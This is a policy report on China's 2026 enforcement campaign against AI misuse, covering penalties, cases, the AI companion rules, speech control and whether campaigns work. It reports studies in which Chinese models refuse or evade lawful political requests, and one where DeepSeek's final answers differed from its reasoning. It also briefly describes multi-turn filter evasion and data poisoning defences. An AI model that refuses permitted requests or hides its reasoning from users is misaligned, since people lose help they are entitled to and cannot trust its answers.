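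The bureau didn't say how many inspections or penalties there were, or connect the work to the CAC's campaign. It wants companies that build on a filed model to complete a security assessment as well as register, which is stricter than some local guidance. Guangzhou's guide, for example, lets them register without an assessment report. A company that has satisfied its local cyberspace office could therefore still have trouble with the police.

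### The reporting channel and the 12377 hotline

Anyone in China can report an AI service or AI-made content by phoning 12377, the CAC's national hotline for harmful online material. The hotline is much older than the campaign, but in June 2026 the CAC's reporting centre added a special section for AI that covers all 14 problem types. GMTEight's *The Cyberspace Administration of China has opened a "Special Reporting Area"* (2026) lists a website, an app, and the centre's Weibo and WeChat accounts as other ways to use it.

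Officials probably found few of the 14,000 products through the reporting channel. MLex's *Chinese regulator launches reporting portal for AI-linked violations* (2026) is dated 12 June, less than four weeks before the CAC announced its first-phase totals. Officials would have had to receive, verify and act on complaints within that time. The channel could have mattered more in the second phase, when the campaign turned to content that ordinary users are more likely to notice.

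Most people complain to the platform. In August 2025, the public made 19.46 million reports about pornography, gambling, rumours and other online material, according to Huanqiu's *今年8月全国受理网络违法和不良信息举报1946.4万件* (2025).

| Who received the report | Reports in August 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Major platforms | 18.40 million | 95% |
| Local cyberspace offices | 635,000 | 3% |
| The CAC's reporting centre | 426,000 | 2% |

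These figures cover all subjects, and the share concerning AI is unknown. *China — CIIRC online-report statistics*, a dataset of the centre's monthly bulletins since 2019, notes that China publishes no breakdown by platform or type of complaint. The totals also don't show how many reports were correct. Complaints can come from rival companies as well as worried parents, so it is important to check them afterwards.

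Shanghai's office has focused on the platforms' own complaint systems. During the 2025 campaign, Xiaohongshu and Bilibili opened channels for reporting harmful AI content, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). In 2026, the office had platforms upgrade their channels. Given where the public sends its reports, improving these channels may well be more useful than adding another government hotline.

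### What the five provincial offices did

The July statement gives each of the five local offices a sentence or so. The table sets out what the CAC credited to each.

| Office | Finding problems | Getting them fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | platform self-checks, patrols, technical screening, verified leads | removed a batch of apps and accounts |
| Shanghai | better complaint systems on platforms | set requirements by type of platform, had platforms publish notices of their clean-ups |
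| Zhejiang | reviews of models' filtering, training data and exposure to poisoning | had companies improve how systems judge meaning and retest them often |
| Jiangsu | its own complaint window for five types of violation | verified tips and acted on them |
| Guangdong | technical patrols, with people reviewing the results | on-site supervision, summonses and penalties, coordinated across departments |

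Zhejiang's approach differs most from the others because it deals with the system that produces the bad output. One of its methods was regression testing, which means rerunning the same tests after every change to see whether anything has broken. This suits AI models well because retraining a chatbot to be more helpful can easily make it more willing to answer questions it used to refuse, and nobody will notice unless someone asks those questions again.

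Jiangsu's reporting window was narrower than the national channel, taking tips on five types of violation, including data poisoning and missing labels. Guangdong's entry was the only one of the five to mention on-site supervision, which lets officials check things that complaints and patrols of public pages can't show, such as whether anyone monitors the service at night.

This evidence is a poor basis for ranking the offices, because the CAC chose the examples, gave no results for individual methods, and may have left out work that several offices do. Beijing's office, for example, presumably summons companies too.

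### What the five companies did

The CAC also named five companies as examples of tighter control, although Digital Policy Alert misleadingly lists them as parties to an investigation.

Of the five measures, only Huawei's extra app-store check on filings and labels directly controls whether other companies' products reach users.

Alibaba improved its digital fingerprinting and keyword blocking. A digital fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from a file. When someone uploads a picture, the platform compares its code with those of pictures it has already banned. This check is fast and takes little computing power, but it only catches copies or near-copies, and a generative model can produce a new indecent picture each time.

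Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large models, built a model to review several kinds of media, with a second check for conversations in which the user's intention changes partway through. For example, someone might discuss the plot of their crime novel with a chatbot for ten messages, then ask for a working recipe for the poison. A filter that checks one message at a time can miss this because each message may look fairly innocent on its own.

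MiniMax blocked attempts to write viruses and phishing software. To stop data poisoning, DeepSeek added software that looks for anomalies in data as the company collects and prepares it for training. This should work best against crude attacks, such as thousands of nearly identical pages. A few hundred well-written false documents would be much harder to detect.

All five descriptions come from the CAC, and none includes figures that would show how well the safeguards the companies installed work, such as the number of attacks blocked or the share of harmless requests refused by mistake.

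Zhipu was named as an example, but in May 2025 a government cybersecurity centre cited its chatbot, Zhipu Qingyan, among 35 apps that had collected personal data illegally. OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025) reports that the centre found the apps on one app store, Yingyongbao, over about a month.

### App stores as checkpoints

App stores handle much of the enforcement, because a regulator can reach thousands of developers through a handful of stores. During the second phase, the stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo set stricter standards for developers and rechecked apps they already offered, according to Xinhua.

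Apple added its own check in November 2026, after the campaign had ended. It gave developers a page for submitting their AI compliance documents for mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). The requirement covers chatbots, image and video generators, and tools for editing voices or faces. Developers using another company's model may also have to show an agreement permitting this. Developers of new apps must provide the information when they apply, while those with existing apps have until 31 January 2027.

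That deadline could work better against unfiled apps than a lot of patrolling, because developers have to come forward when a store requires a filing number, and inspectors don't have to search for bad apps among a great many others. The requirement doesn't cover websites, though, or stop developers from falsely describing what their apps do.

### From a summons to closure

The mildest formal step is a summons (*yuetan*), a meeting at which officials tell a company what is wrong and what they expect it to do. They can also order corrections by a deadline, issue a warning or criticise the company publicly. The harsher penalties are fines, delisting, suspension of the service and closure. According to The Next Web, officials can also refer serious cases to the police for criminal investigation. They can combine several of these steps and don't have to take them in order.

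The available penalties depend on which law the company has broken.

| Law or rule | Example of a violation | First penalties | If the company refuses to correct it, or the case is serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI (2023), where no other law sets a penalty | offering an unfiled chatbot | warning, public criticism, order to correct | suspension of the service |
| Algorithm recommendation provisions (2022), where no other law sets a penalty | failing to file an algorithm | warning, public criticism, order to correct | suspension of updates and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
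| Cybersecurity Law, as amended | leaving banned content online | order to correct, warning, public criticism, possible fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan | fine of 500,000 to 2 million yuan, possible suspension or closure |
| Personal Information Protection Law (2021) | collecting face data unlawfully | order to correct, warning, confiscation of unlawful income | up to 1 million yuan for refusing; in serious cases up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover |

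The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026, so it applied to the 2026 campaign but not to the 2025 one. A company that leaves banned content online now faces a fine of 2 million to 10 million yuan if the consequences are especially serious, and each manager responsible can be fined 200,000 to 1 million yuan. The old maximum for a company was 500,000 yuan. Dai (2025), in *China Monthly Data Protection Update*, noted that the draft amendment also provided for lighter penalties, or none, in some circumstances.

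The Next Web described the 2026 campaign as having more "legal teeth" than its predecessor. This is true for a platform that hosts harmful material, but less so for a start-up that hasn't filed its chatbot. The large fines in the Cybersecurity Law are for operators that fail to deal with banned information, which doesn't obviously cover a missing filing, and the Interim Measures have no fine of their own. Removal from app stores is therefore likely to hurt a small unfiled service far more than any fine.

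The CAC hasn't said how many of the 14,000 products received each penalty. A separate 2026 privacy campaign offers a rough comparison. Xinhua's *China cracks down on apps for infringement of personal information* (2026) reports that the authorities told more than 4,000 apps and software kits to correct problems, publicly named over 1,100 and penalised over 400, or about one for every ten told to make corrections.

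Shanghai's telecoms regulator followed a similar pattern in 2025. *China's 2025 Personal Information Protection Campaign*, an article on the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, reports that the regulator inspected more than 5,000 apps, notified 750 of problems and removed 207 that failed to fix them. More than two-thirds of the apps with problems stayed in the stores. If officials treat stand-alone AI apps the same way, most will get a chance to correct the problem. A user-built character probably won't, because deleting it is easier for the host than negotiating with its creator.

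### Four cases from 2025 and 2026

The CAC's July statement contains no individual case against an app, so the best examples come from the months before the campaign.

The first is a face-swapping app from Zhejiang. Users could put a new face into a video or photo, or make a still picture dance. He Jing reports that the company hadn't carried out the required security assessment and didn't label the results clearly. The CAC found violations of four sets of rules, and officials ordered app stores to delist the app. The published account doesn't mention a fine or a chance to correct the faults first. The CAC publicised the case on 16 September 2025. The Next Web places it in the first phase of that year's campaign, which could be right despite the September date, since officials often publicise a case well after dealing with it.

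In Shanghai, officials treated unfiled and other non-compliant services differently depending on how the operators responded. Bird & Bird's *China TMT*, a law firm newsletter, summarises the results the city's office announced in November 2025. Local app stores delisted 54 apps at the office's direction. Officials rechecked 26 websites they had previously told to remove AI functions, to see whether the problems had returned. They opened formal cases against three sites that refused to make corrections and penalised them under the 2023 Interim Measures. Another five sites had skipped a security assessment or offered to ghostwrite academic papers. Officials did not punish them because they were first offenders, but made them remove the functions and advised them on how to file.

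The office described the three penalties as its first under the Interim Measures, which had been in force for more than two years. MLex's *Shanghai tightens AI enforcement, echoing Chinese government's broader crackdown* (2025) gives the same numbers of apps and sites but no amounts. The three penalised services may be the same ones TechNode reported in June 2025, in which case Shanghai penalised three unfiled services that year, not six.

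The other two cases concern labels. On 25 November 2025 the CAC announced action against a batch of unnamed apps. Some had produced AI content without a visible label, or left the label out of exported files or the metadata. Others had distributed such content without checking for labels or giving users a way to declare it. MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025) reports that officials summoned the operators, set deadlines for corrections, and removed apps from stores or shut them down.

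The case against ByteDance's Jianying, Jimeng and Maoxiang followed five months later. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reports "strict penalties on responsible personnel" in addition to the summons and warnings. The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law and the rules on generative AI and labels, but didn't say what the penalties on staff were.

Jiang doesn't mention any delisting, so ByteDance seems to have received a lighter penalty than at least some of the small apps in November. That may be justified if ByteDance's failures were less serious or it fixed them faster. But Jianying is a very popular video editor, and removing it would have annoyed far more people than removing an obscure app. There is too little published information to tell whether its popularity protected it.

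### Review and appeal

A company facing a formal penalty has the usual rights under China's general administrative law. Officials must first tell it the facts, their reasons and the legal basis, and hear its defence. If they plan a large fine or a closure, the company has five working days after being notified to request a hearing. After the decision, it normally has 60 days to apply for administrative reconsideration, in which a government body reviews the decision, or six months to sue. If the CAC made the decision, it also handles the reconsideration. Neither route normally suspends the penalty, so an app could be offline for most of a year before the company wins its case.

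These rights are weaker when officials act through someone else. In the Zhejiang case, officials sent the delisting order to the app stores. In principle, Chinese law lets the developer argue that it has an interest in the order and should be able to challenge it. But the developer might not have a copy of the order, and the stores could say they were only enforcing their own terms. A summons is even harder to challenge because it isn't formally a penalty.

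Someone whose chatbot character is deleted usually has to complain to the platform first. If that fails, it is mainly a contract dispute. The Beijing Internet Court published eight model cases in September 2025. According to He Jing's summary of one, the court held that a platform may use an algorithm to detect AI-made content, but breaches its contract with the user if it doesn't reasonably explain the result. The creator of a deleted character could try the same argument, though hardly anyone will go to court over a hobby project.

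## Does the campaign protect users, control speech, or both?

On paper, the campaign does both. The CAC's list of offences includes impersonation, fake disasters and harm to children, but also AI answers with the wrong "value orientation" and disrespectful versions of classic novels. How much of the enforcement served each purpose is less clear. The cases that the CAC published on 2 September 2026, alongside its second-phase totals, mostly involve deception, sex, violence or children, and none is openly political. But the CAC chose those cases, and they are a tiny share of the accounts it acted against.

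### The seven groups of cases

The CAC's notice, reprinted by Xinhua, describes what the accounts posted but contains little about who was harmed, so the last two columns of this table rely partly on judgement.

| Cases | Who is harmed | What makes it an offence |
|---|---|---|
| Altered classics and "digital swill" | nobody in particular | taste and cultural values |
| False disaster footage and other false information | people who panic or buy something on a false claim | mostly deception |
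| Impersonation | the person copied, and fans who believe it | deception and lack of consent |
| Violent or vulgar content | viewers who didn't want to see it | mostly taste |
| Harm to minors | children who watch it or appear in it | harm, with some taste |
| AI-run fake accounts | users and honest creators | deception |
| Sexual content in AI agents | children who use the agents | harm to children, taste for adults |

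Action against three of the groups would be easy to defend in almost any country. In the impersonation cases, people swapped faces and voices to show public figures dancing suggestively, hugging or kissing, then used the clips for marketing. In the fake-account cases, people promoted software that runs accounts and writes comments as if it were a person. The false-information cases included invented disaster and rescue scenes, and digital humans that sold goods with false claims. The CAC says some of this content misled older people and caused panic.

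A police case from the same year shows the harm more clearly. Global Times' *China’s MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026) describes a video in which the glass-bottomed bridge at Zhangjiajie, a tourist site in Hunan, breaks apart while people flee. The man who made it wanted to gain followers, and his caption advised people to stay at home. Police took "criminal compulsory measures" against him, which range from bail to arrest. The case was part of a separate police campaign, Clean Internet 2026.

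Businesses also benefit from rules against false information. In August the police published 14 cases of rumours about companies, several involving AI, according to Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026). Two men had used AI to fake car crashes. A third had falsely claimed that a company's genuine video was AI-made, which a labelling rule would not have prevented. Most of those involved received administrative penalties, and one faced criminal charges.

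The action against altered classics is much harder to defend as user protection. The accounts used AI to change the personalities of major characters in *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* and *Journey to the West* and to invent sensational plots. The CAC doesn't claim that anyone mistook these for the originals. Writers, and later film-makers, have reworked both novels for centuries, sometimes very freely, and the notice includes no test for distinguishing a bad adaptation from an unlawful one.

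Other groups mix harmful content with content that is a matter of taste. The false-information cases include "feudal superstition", an official term for practices such as fortune-telling, which are different from fake reports of a flood. The violent and vulgar cases include horror, but the CAC doesn't say whether children saw it. The sexual agents would have been unlawful even if only adults had used them, because China bans pornography for everyone.

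### The rules on AI companions

Some of these agents may also fall under new rules for AI companions, which took effect on 15 July 2026, midway through the campaign. The CAC issued them with four other government bodies. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the provider of a companion must:

- never offer a virtual partner or family member to anyone under 18, and get a parent's consent before offering any other companion to a child under 14
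- remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and stop promptly when they ask to leave
- step in if a user shows signs of planning suicide or faces a major financial loss, and contact a guardian or emergency contact
- get separate consent before training a model on sensitive personal information from users' chats

The rules also protect users by barring providers from designing a companion to replace real relationships or make people dependent on it. The heaviest fine specific to these rules, 100,000 to 200,000 yuan, is for violations that damage someone's life or health.

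But the article that bans encouraging suicide also bans content that harms the nation's honour, violates socialist core values or promotes "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of the past that challenge its own. An AI companion that responds well to a suicidal teenager could still break the rules by discussing a version of history the Party rejects.

*China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, describes the draft as a significant move beyond China's early focus on content controls, towards a wider range of social harms. Chinese policy discussions often cited the case of a Florida mother who sued Character.ai after her son's suicide.

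The government then softened the draft, which had required a human to take over any conversation in which a user clearly raised self-harm. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum warned that this could make things worse for someone who thought the chat was private. The final rules still require providers to intervene, but a human no longer has to take over. The draft had also required companies to get consent before training on any chat data. The final rules protect users' data less, requiring consent only for sensitive personal information. Singer and Sheehan had expected this change because the original requirement would have been a major blow to AI companies.

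The final rules kept the draft's political requirements, including that training data be consistent with socialist core values. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction*, which covered the draft, noted that turning this requirement into practical compliance steps would be a major challenge.

California passed a similar law in October 2025. It requires a reminder after three hours instead of two, and both sets of rules require chatbots to direct people at risk towards help. The main difference is that a user in California can sue the company for damages, while China relies mainly on the CAC to enforce its rules. If the CAC ignores a harmful companion chatbot, users in China have less chance of forcing the company to change.

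Chinese scholars disagree about the approach. Xin (2026) argues in *价值嵌入与程序防御* that American laws treat AI as a neutral tool and leave users to choose their relationships with it, while China's draft recognised that users are vulnerable and built social values into the design. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, support regulation but think the final rules need clearer definitions. They also think the rules identify vulnerable people too crudely and should take a user's mental state into account.

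### The summer action for minors

The separate campaign for minors that began on 20 July has the same mixture. Most of the CAC's full notice concerns conduct that nearly any parent would want stopped, such as adults posing as friends to get private photos from children, recruiters asking girls to model underwear, choking challenges, and sellers using coded language to offer e-cigarettes. Several parts of the notice involve AI, including characters that give flirtatious answers and sellers who use face-swapping to help minors get past identity checks.

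The notice also targets staged videos of truancy and "lying flat", on the grounds that they promote bad values. Lying flat means giving up on the competition for grades, jobs and promotion. A video that teaches children to skip school could do some harm, but young people also talk about "lying flat" to complain about long hours and poor prospects. The notice doesn't explain how platforms should distinguish these complaints from harmful videos.

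The campaign's second phase deals more with platform design. Companies may not build recommendation systems that encourage addiction or excessive spending, or use features such as "people nearby" to draw minors into unsuitable friendships. Inspectors also check children's smartwatches for harmful chats. These measures restrict what companies do to children and have little effect on what anyone can say.

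### The official case

Officials defend the campaign on the grounds that AI has made familiar harms much easier to produce. A convincing video of a collapsing bridge, which once took skill and time, now takes a short prompt. Victims often can't protect themselves, because an older shopper may not recognise a digital human and a child can't judge the motives behind an AI companion. If regulators waited for each victim to complain, most of the harm would go unaddressed.

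Officials also present the campaign as good for the industry. Xinhua reports that the CAC's parallel goal is the healthy and orderly development of AI applications. This argument has some merit, since a company that pays for filters and age checks is at a disadvantage if its rivals can skip them. *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026), a report in a state newspaper, similarly lists the aims of the companion rules as healthy development, citizens' lawful rights, national security and the public interest.

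Some of the second-phase work fits this defence well because it doesn't require officials to judge anyone's opinions. Shanghai's office arranged for an educational package to be published to help people recognise AI risks. Platforms expanded their databases of faces and voiceprints to catch impersonation, although this means they hold more biometric data.

The user-protection defence is weakest where the harm is hardest to identify. It explains why the CAC removed fake disaster content, but not why it needed to defend the characters in *Journey to the West*. Officials could reply that a society may also protect its culture, but they would then be arguing for controlling some speech without denying that the campaign does so.

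### The critics' case

Critics object less to the published cases than to the system behind them. The campaign group Human Rights in China argues in its *Digital Rights Report* (2026) that China treats censorship and ideological conformity as parts of AI safety. It cites a July 2026 study by two research groups, which found that China's technical standards classify departures from Party-approved narratives as a content security risk.

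Article 4 of the 2023 rules on generative AI requires providers to "adhere to the core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion (Sidley, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). The security assessment tests models for political risks. So when the CAC makes an unfiled chatbot go through filing, it also makes the company install political filters, even if the chatbot's only known fault was that it hadn't been filed. This may be the most direct way the 2026 campaign restricts speech, and it wouldn't appear in any list of political cases.

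Vague offences also encourage platforms to remove too much, because they can be fined heavily for leaving banned content online but are unlikely to suffer much for deleting a harmless post. HRIC reports two signs of excessive removal in 2026. Tencent's QQ Space apparently blocked a Communist Youth League video celebrating the Party's anniversary, and a WeChat blogger couldn't work out why the platform had rejected readers' innocuous comments. Neither case has a known link to the AI campaign, but the same companies carry out much of the campaign.

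Rules against abuse can also protect officials. Zheng (2026), in *China bans 11 online activities under tighter rules to curb rumours, cyberbullies*, reports that cyber police punished two people for trolling a village official over "gold" earrings. That could have been harassment, an accusation of corruption, or both. An independent body would be useful in such cases, but the CAC reviews its own decisions, and few people would go to court over one removed post. Under the companion rules, users take complaints to the provider.

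Officials can partly answer the charge that the campaign controls speech, because a model fails the security assessment if it refuses too many questions on subjects such as China's political system. But a model can answer questions about the system and still refuse to help someone criticise it. Researchers have tested how Chinese models handle both kinds of request.

### What tests of Chinese models have found

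In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked each of nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. They took their topics from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked.

When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five models from outside China refused more than 3% of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

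Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions to check whether the Chinese models refused more because they were less capable or had different training data. On these questions, the gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller. The language of the question also mattered less than where the developer was based. These results make deliberate political filtering a more likely explanation, but Pan and Xu say their study doesn't prove that regulation caused it.

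Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, such as organising a petition. They set each request in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the city names and the word for the government, for a total of 216 requests. The table shows how often models refused the requests in English.

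| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when asked about Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user towards official channels.

The Chinese models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express a view (60% against 33%). They refused 54% even when the user wanted to organise support for the government. Earlier research found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors often left criticism online but removed posts that could lead people to organise.

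The models also refused 42% of requests that only criticised the government. They weren't confusing criticism with organising. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead, the three that never declined correctly labelled 95% of the criticism as not mobilising anyone. Developers may block too much because they risk more from a missed violation than from an unnecessary refusal. The experiment doesn't separate this from the effects of training data or general safety training.

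Refusal rates can also understate control, because models can restrict what they say without refusing a request. When the requests were in Chinese, the gap in refusal rates between those set in China and those set abroad fell from 62 percentage points to about 20, but the models gave evasive or heavily qualified answers to 23% of the political requests, compared with 2% in English. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, similarly found few refusals but substantial differences between the model's reasoning and its final answer. These differences were most noticeable when a prompt mentioned the Chinese government or contained mobilising language.

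A chatbot's refusal can reflect a lack of knowledge rather than censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about those from other regions. But its count of refusals included some answers in which a model said it didn't know who the person was.

Western models have a milder version of the same problem. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, which independently reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten leading models, including some from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The board asked them to criticise governments in five restrictive countries, including China and Saudi Arabia, and five permissive ones, Suzor explains in *An Export We Don’t Want*. According to HRIC, the models refused 34% of the requests about restrictive countries and 14%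 of the others. Training data may be part of the reason. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

None of these studies compared the same models before and after the 2026 campaign, so they can't show that it increased political refusals. They also tested general-purpose models, whereas most of the 14,000 products the campaign acted on were probably characters that users had built on platforms. The studies do show that Chinese models already had strong political restrictions, which the campaign could reinforce.

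The best evidence that a campaign controlled political speech comes from 2025. Pan and Xu quote a report in which the CAC presented political filtering as an achievement of that year's AI campaign. The CAC credited two companies, 360 and DeepInsight Technology, with better blocking of "politically sensitive and pornographic content". It didn't use that phrase in its 2026 reports, but it praised companies for improving the same kinds of filters. Given what the 2023 rules require, the improved filters very likely cover political content too.

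### The cases the CAC didn't publish

The September notice gives 23 partly masked account names, out of more than 49,000 accounts. If 5% of the accounts (about 2,450) had been political, a random sample of 23 would still have roughly a 30% chance of including none. The sample also wasn't random, since the CAC picked cases to educate the public and had little reason to advertise any that would look like censorship.

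Orders about political content often reach the public only through leaks. HRIC points to 718 censorship directives sent to the video platform LeTV between 2017 and 2020, which the website China Digital Times published in 2026. So if an official list includes no political cases, that is only weak evidence that there were none. It doesn't suggest there were many either, since the undisclosed accounts may well be mostly more fake celebrities and lewd cartoons.

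Protecting users and controlling speech are hardest to separate when platforms remove false disaster information. In July 2026, a dam at the Liulan Reservoir in Guangxi failed after heavy storms, and more than 26 people died. HRIC reports the disappearance of WeChat posts asking why the dam had failed a year after a costly safety upgrade. There is no sign that these posts were AI-made or that the AI campaign was responsible for their removal. But a platform told to clear disaster rumours that month could have deleted both a fake flood video and a fair question about the dam, and the CAC would have counted both as unlawful content. Outsiders would need to see a sample of what the platforms removed, with the reason for each decision, to tell such cases apart.

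## Do enforcement campaigns of this kind change behaviour?

Chinese enforcement campaigns often change behaviour while they last, and some of the change can persist if companies expect inspectors to return. The best evidence is from pollution control, where researchers could measure emissions before, during and after an inspection. There doesn't seem to be a comparable study of AI services. The CAC's totals are a poor substitute because they count actions by officials and platforms, which can be numerous without having much lasting effect.

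### How to tell whether a campaign worked

Other measures would be more useful than removal counts for judging whether a campaign changes behaviour. Suppose a platform removes 800 lewd AI characters in June, users build 800 more, and the platform removes those in August. It can report 1,600 removals, though users are making as many lewd characters as before.

| Measure | How someone could collect it | What seems to be public for 2026 |
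|---|---|---|
| Share of services in breach | test a random sample before the campaign, during it and six months later | nothing |
| Reappearance after removal | look for the same character, creator or app a month later | nothing |
| Fraud losses | add up the money people lose to cloned voices, fake endorsements and similar scams | nothing linked to the campaign |
| Complaints | count complaints about AI, relative to the number of users | monthly totals for all subjects |

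Testing random samples of AI agents would probably give the clearest answer, and it needn't cost much. If inspectors tested 1,000 agents in April and another 1,000 in August, and the share breaking the rules fell from 5% to 2%, the drop would be too large to put down to chance. They could test another 1,000 in winter to see whether it had lasted.

Some companies already have data on losses. The Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation reports that the city's police help shopping platforms improve the software that detects malicious compensation claims, some of which use AI-generated fakes. The platforms could publish what they paid out on such claims before and after a campaign.

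The public made 17.4 million reports of harmful online material in September 2026, just after the campaign, down 3.2% from August and 6.3% from a year earlier, according to Xinhua. But these reports cover all kinds of harmful material, including gambling and pornography, not just AI misuse. The fall from August may also be seasonal. The public made 19.46 million reports in August 2025, so the number must have dropped by between 4% and 5% that September too. Complaints can also rise because a campaign advertises the hotline, or fall because people have given up on it.

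### What happened when pollution inspectors left

Between December 2015 and late 2017, the central government sent environmental inspectors to every province in mainland China for four or five weeks at a time. They punished over 29,000 companies, imposed 1.4 billion yuan in fines and held almost 18,000 officials accountable. *Crackdowns in Hierarchies* (Karplus and Wu, 2019) analysed frequent readings of sulphur dioxide, a major air pollutant, from coal power plants. The readings fell by 25% to 27% during the inspections, then returned to their earlier level within about two months.

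Plant managers evidently knew how to reduce pollution. They had used short-term measures that also reduced electricity production, and after the inspectors left, they ran the plants at higher output than before. Karplus and Wu conclude that managers lacked a lasting incentive to keep pollution low. Pollution rose again fastest at plants accountable to the central government, which had ordered the inspections.

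Inviting complaints didn't help for long. People weren't more likely to complain about the dirtier plants, and the plants they did complain about cut pollution more during the inspection, but their pollution also returned more quickly. This is mildly discouraging for the CAC's reporting channel, though a lewd chatbot is easier to recognise than sulphur dioxide, which is colourless. Karplus and Wu also suggest that inspections may make the state look effective even if pollution returns, which would give leaders a reason to repeat them.

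Other studies of the same inspections found more lasting gains, but their results differ on which pollutants fell. *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?* (Feng, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found lasting improvements mainly in coarse particles and sulphur dioxide. *Does the “Miracle Drug” of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* found reductions in particles and carbon monoxide but no significant fall in sulphur dioxide, and called the inspections' effect "rather limited". *Has central environmental protection inspection improved air quality* found no significant effect on carbon monoxide. City air also depends on weather and traffic, so the power plant readings are probably better evidence of how companies behaved.

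### When the gains last

Companies may behave better between inspections if they expect another one. The government announced plans to repeat its pollution inspections only after the first round. In *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance*, Shen, Wang and Zhang (2025) found that before the inspections became regular, economically important firms broke more environmental standards than others but received fewer penalties. These gaps then narrowed significantly, even between waves of enforcement. This doesn't necessarily contradict Karplus and Wu, who studied the period when plant managers could reasonably hope that the inspectors wouldn't return.

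Campaigns also seem to work better when they improve routine regulation. *Has central environmental protection inspection improved air quality* credits the more durable gains to inspections that strengthened ordinary regulation. *Recentralization and the long-lasting effect of campaign-style enforcement* examined compliance after environmental officials summoned those responsible to talks between 2014 and 2016. The effect lasted longer where the central government had real as well as formal authority. The CAC uses similar summonses, and its place in the Party should give it plenty of both kinds of authority.

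How easily people can return to their old behaviour also matters. Karplus and Wu compare the plants they studied with drivers in Belgium, who can easily slow down for a speed camera and speed up again. An AI company can loosen a filter nearly as easily, and a user can rebuild a deleted character the same day. A filing, by contrast, stays on record, and a company that has programmed its app to add labels has little reason to pay someone to remove the code. If AI follows the same pattern, the 2026 campaign should have longer-lasting effects on filing and labelling than on filters and user-built agents.

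### What campaigns have done online

The study closest to the 2026 case is *The Costs of Silence* (Chi and Ke, 2025), which examines two overlapping Clear and Bright campaigns that the CAC ran in 2023. One was against misconduct by self-media accounts and the other against false or malicious information about companies. The study looks at their effects on Eastmoney Guba, China's largest social media platform for investors. It compares 8,581 influential accounts that survived with 49,368 ordinary active ones, before and after the campaigns began.

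The influential users became more cautious. Compared with ordinary users, they wrote about 7% fewer positive posts and 1% fewer negative ones, and their average tone became more positive. Influential accounts with a negative tone were already more likely to disappear, and this link grew stronger. The effect outlasted the official end of the campaigns in July. Deletions of influential accounts peaked in September, and Shanghai kept enforcing until October.

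But investors don't seem to have ended up better informed. Chi and Ke compared 1,189 companies that had attracted many negative commentators with the same number of similar companies. After the campaigns began, share prices in the first group reflected future earnings less well and reacted more strongly when earnings came out. This suggests that useful criticism disappeared along with the rumours. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the CAC didn't disclose its targets, so Chi and Ke had to infer which companies the campaigns affected most.

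A permanent rule can also fail to change the behaviour it targets. On 28 April 2022 the microblogging platform Weibo began showing users' locations, officially to curb misinformation and foreign influence. *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions* (2025) examined comments on 165 government and media accounts and found no drop in participation by overseas users. Users in China, however, posted fewer comments, especially critical ones, on local issues in other provinces, apparently because their location tags attracted insults about their region.

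Removing content may not change the behaviour of the people who produce it. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. In the second trial, the filter hid nearly all the offensive content, but users went on writing as much of it as before. The filter did not notify them, so they had little reason to change. A Chinese user who loses an account knows it and may be more careful next time, but one whose chatbot character disappears without explanation may make another.

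### Strict, lenient or short of staff?

There is good evidence that China strictly controls what AI models produce. A company needs official approval before it opens a chatbot to the public, and the amended Cybersecurity Law allows fines of up to 10 million yuan for leaving banned content online. According to HRIC, political requirements are increasingly part of how companies design and run AI systems. These facts are weaker evidence that officials punish most violations severely.

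Some evidence suggests that officials treat large companies more leniently. ByteDance seems to have received a lighter penalty for missing labels than some smaller apps, which were removed from app stores. In its September report, which Xinhua reprinted, the CAC credited ten large platforms with better detection of bad content, though every account it listed as an example of a violation was on one of those companies' services. It also said that Zhejiang's office gave major local platforms individual compliance advice and penalised a batch of AI apps with serious problems.

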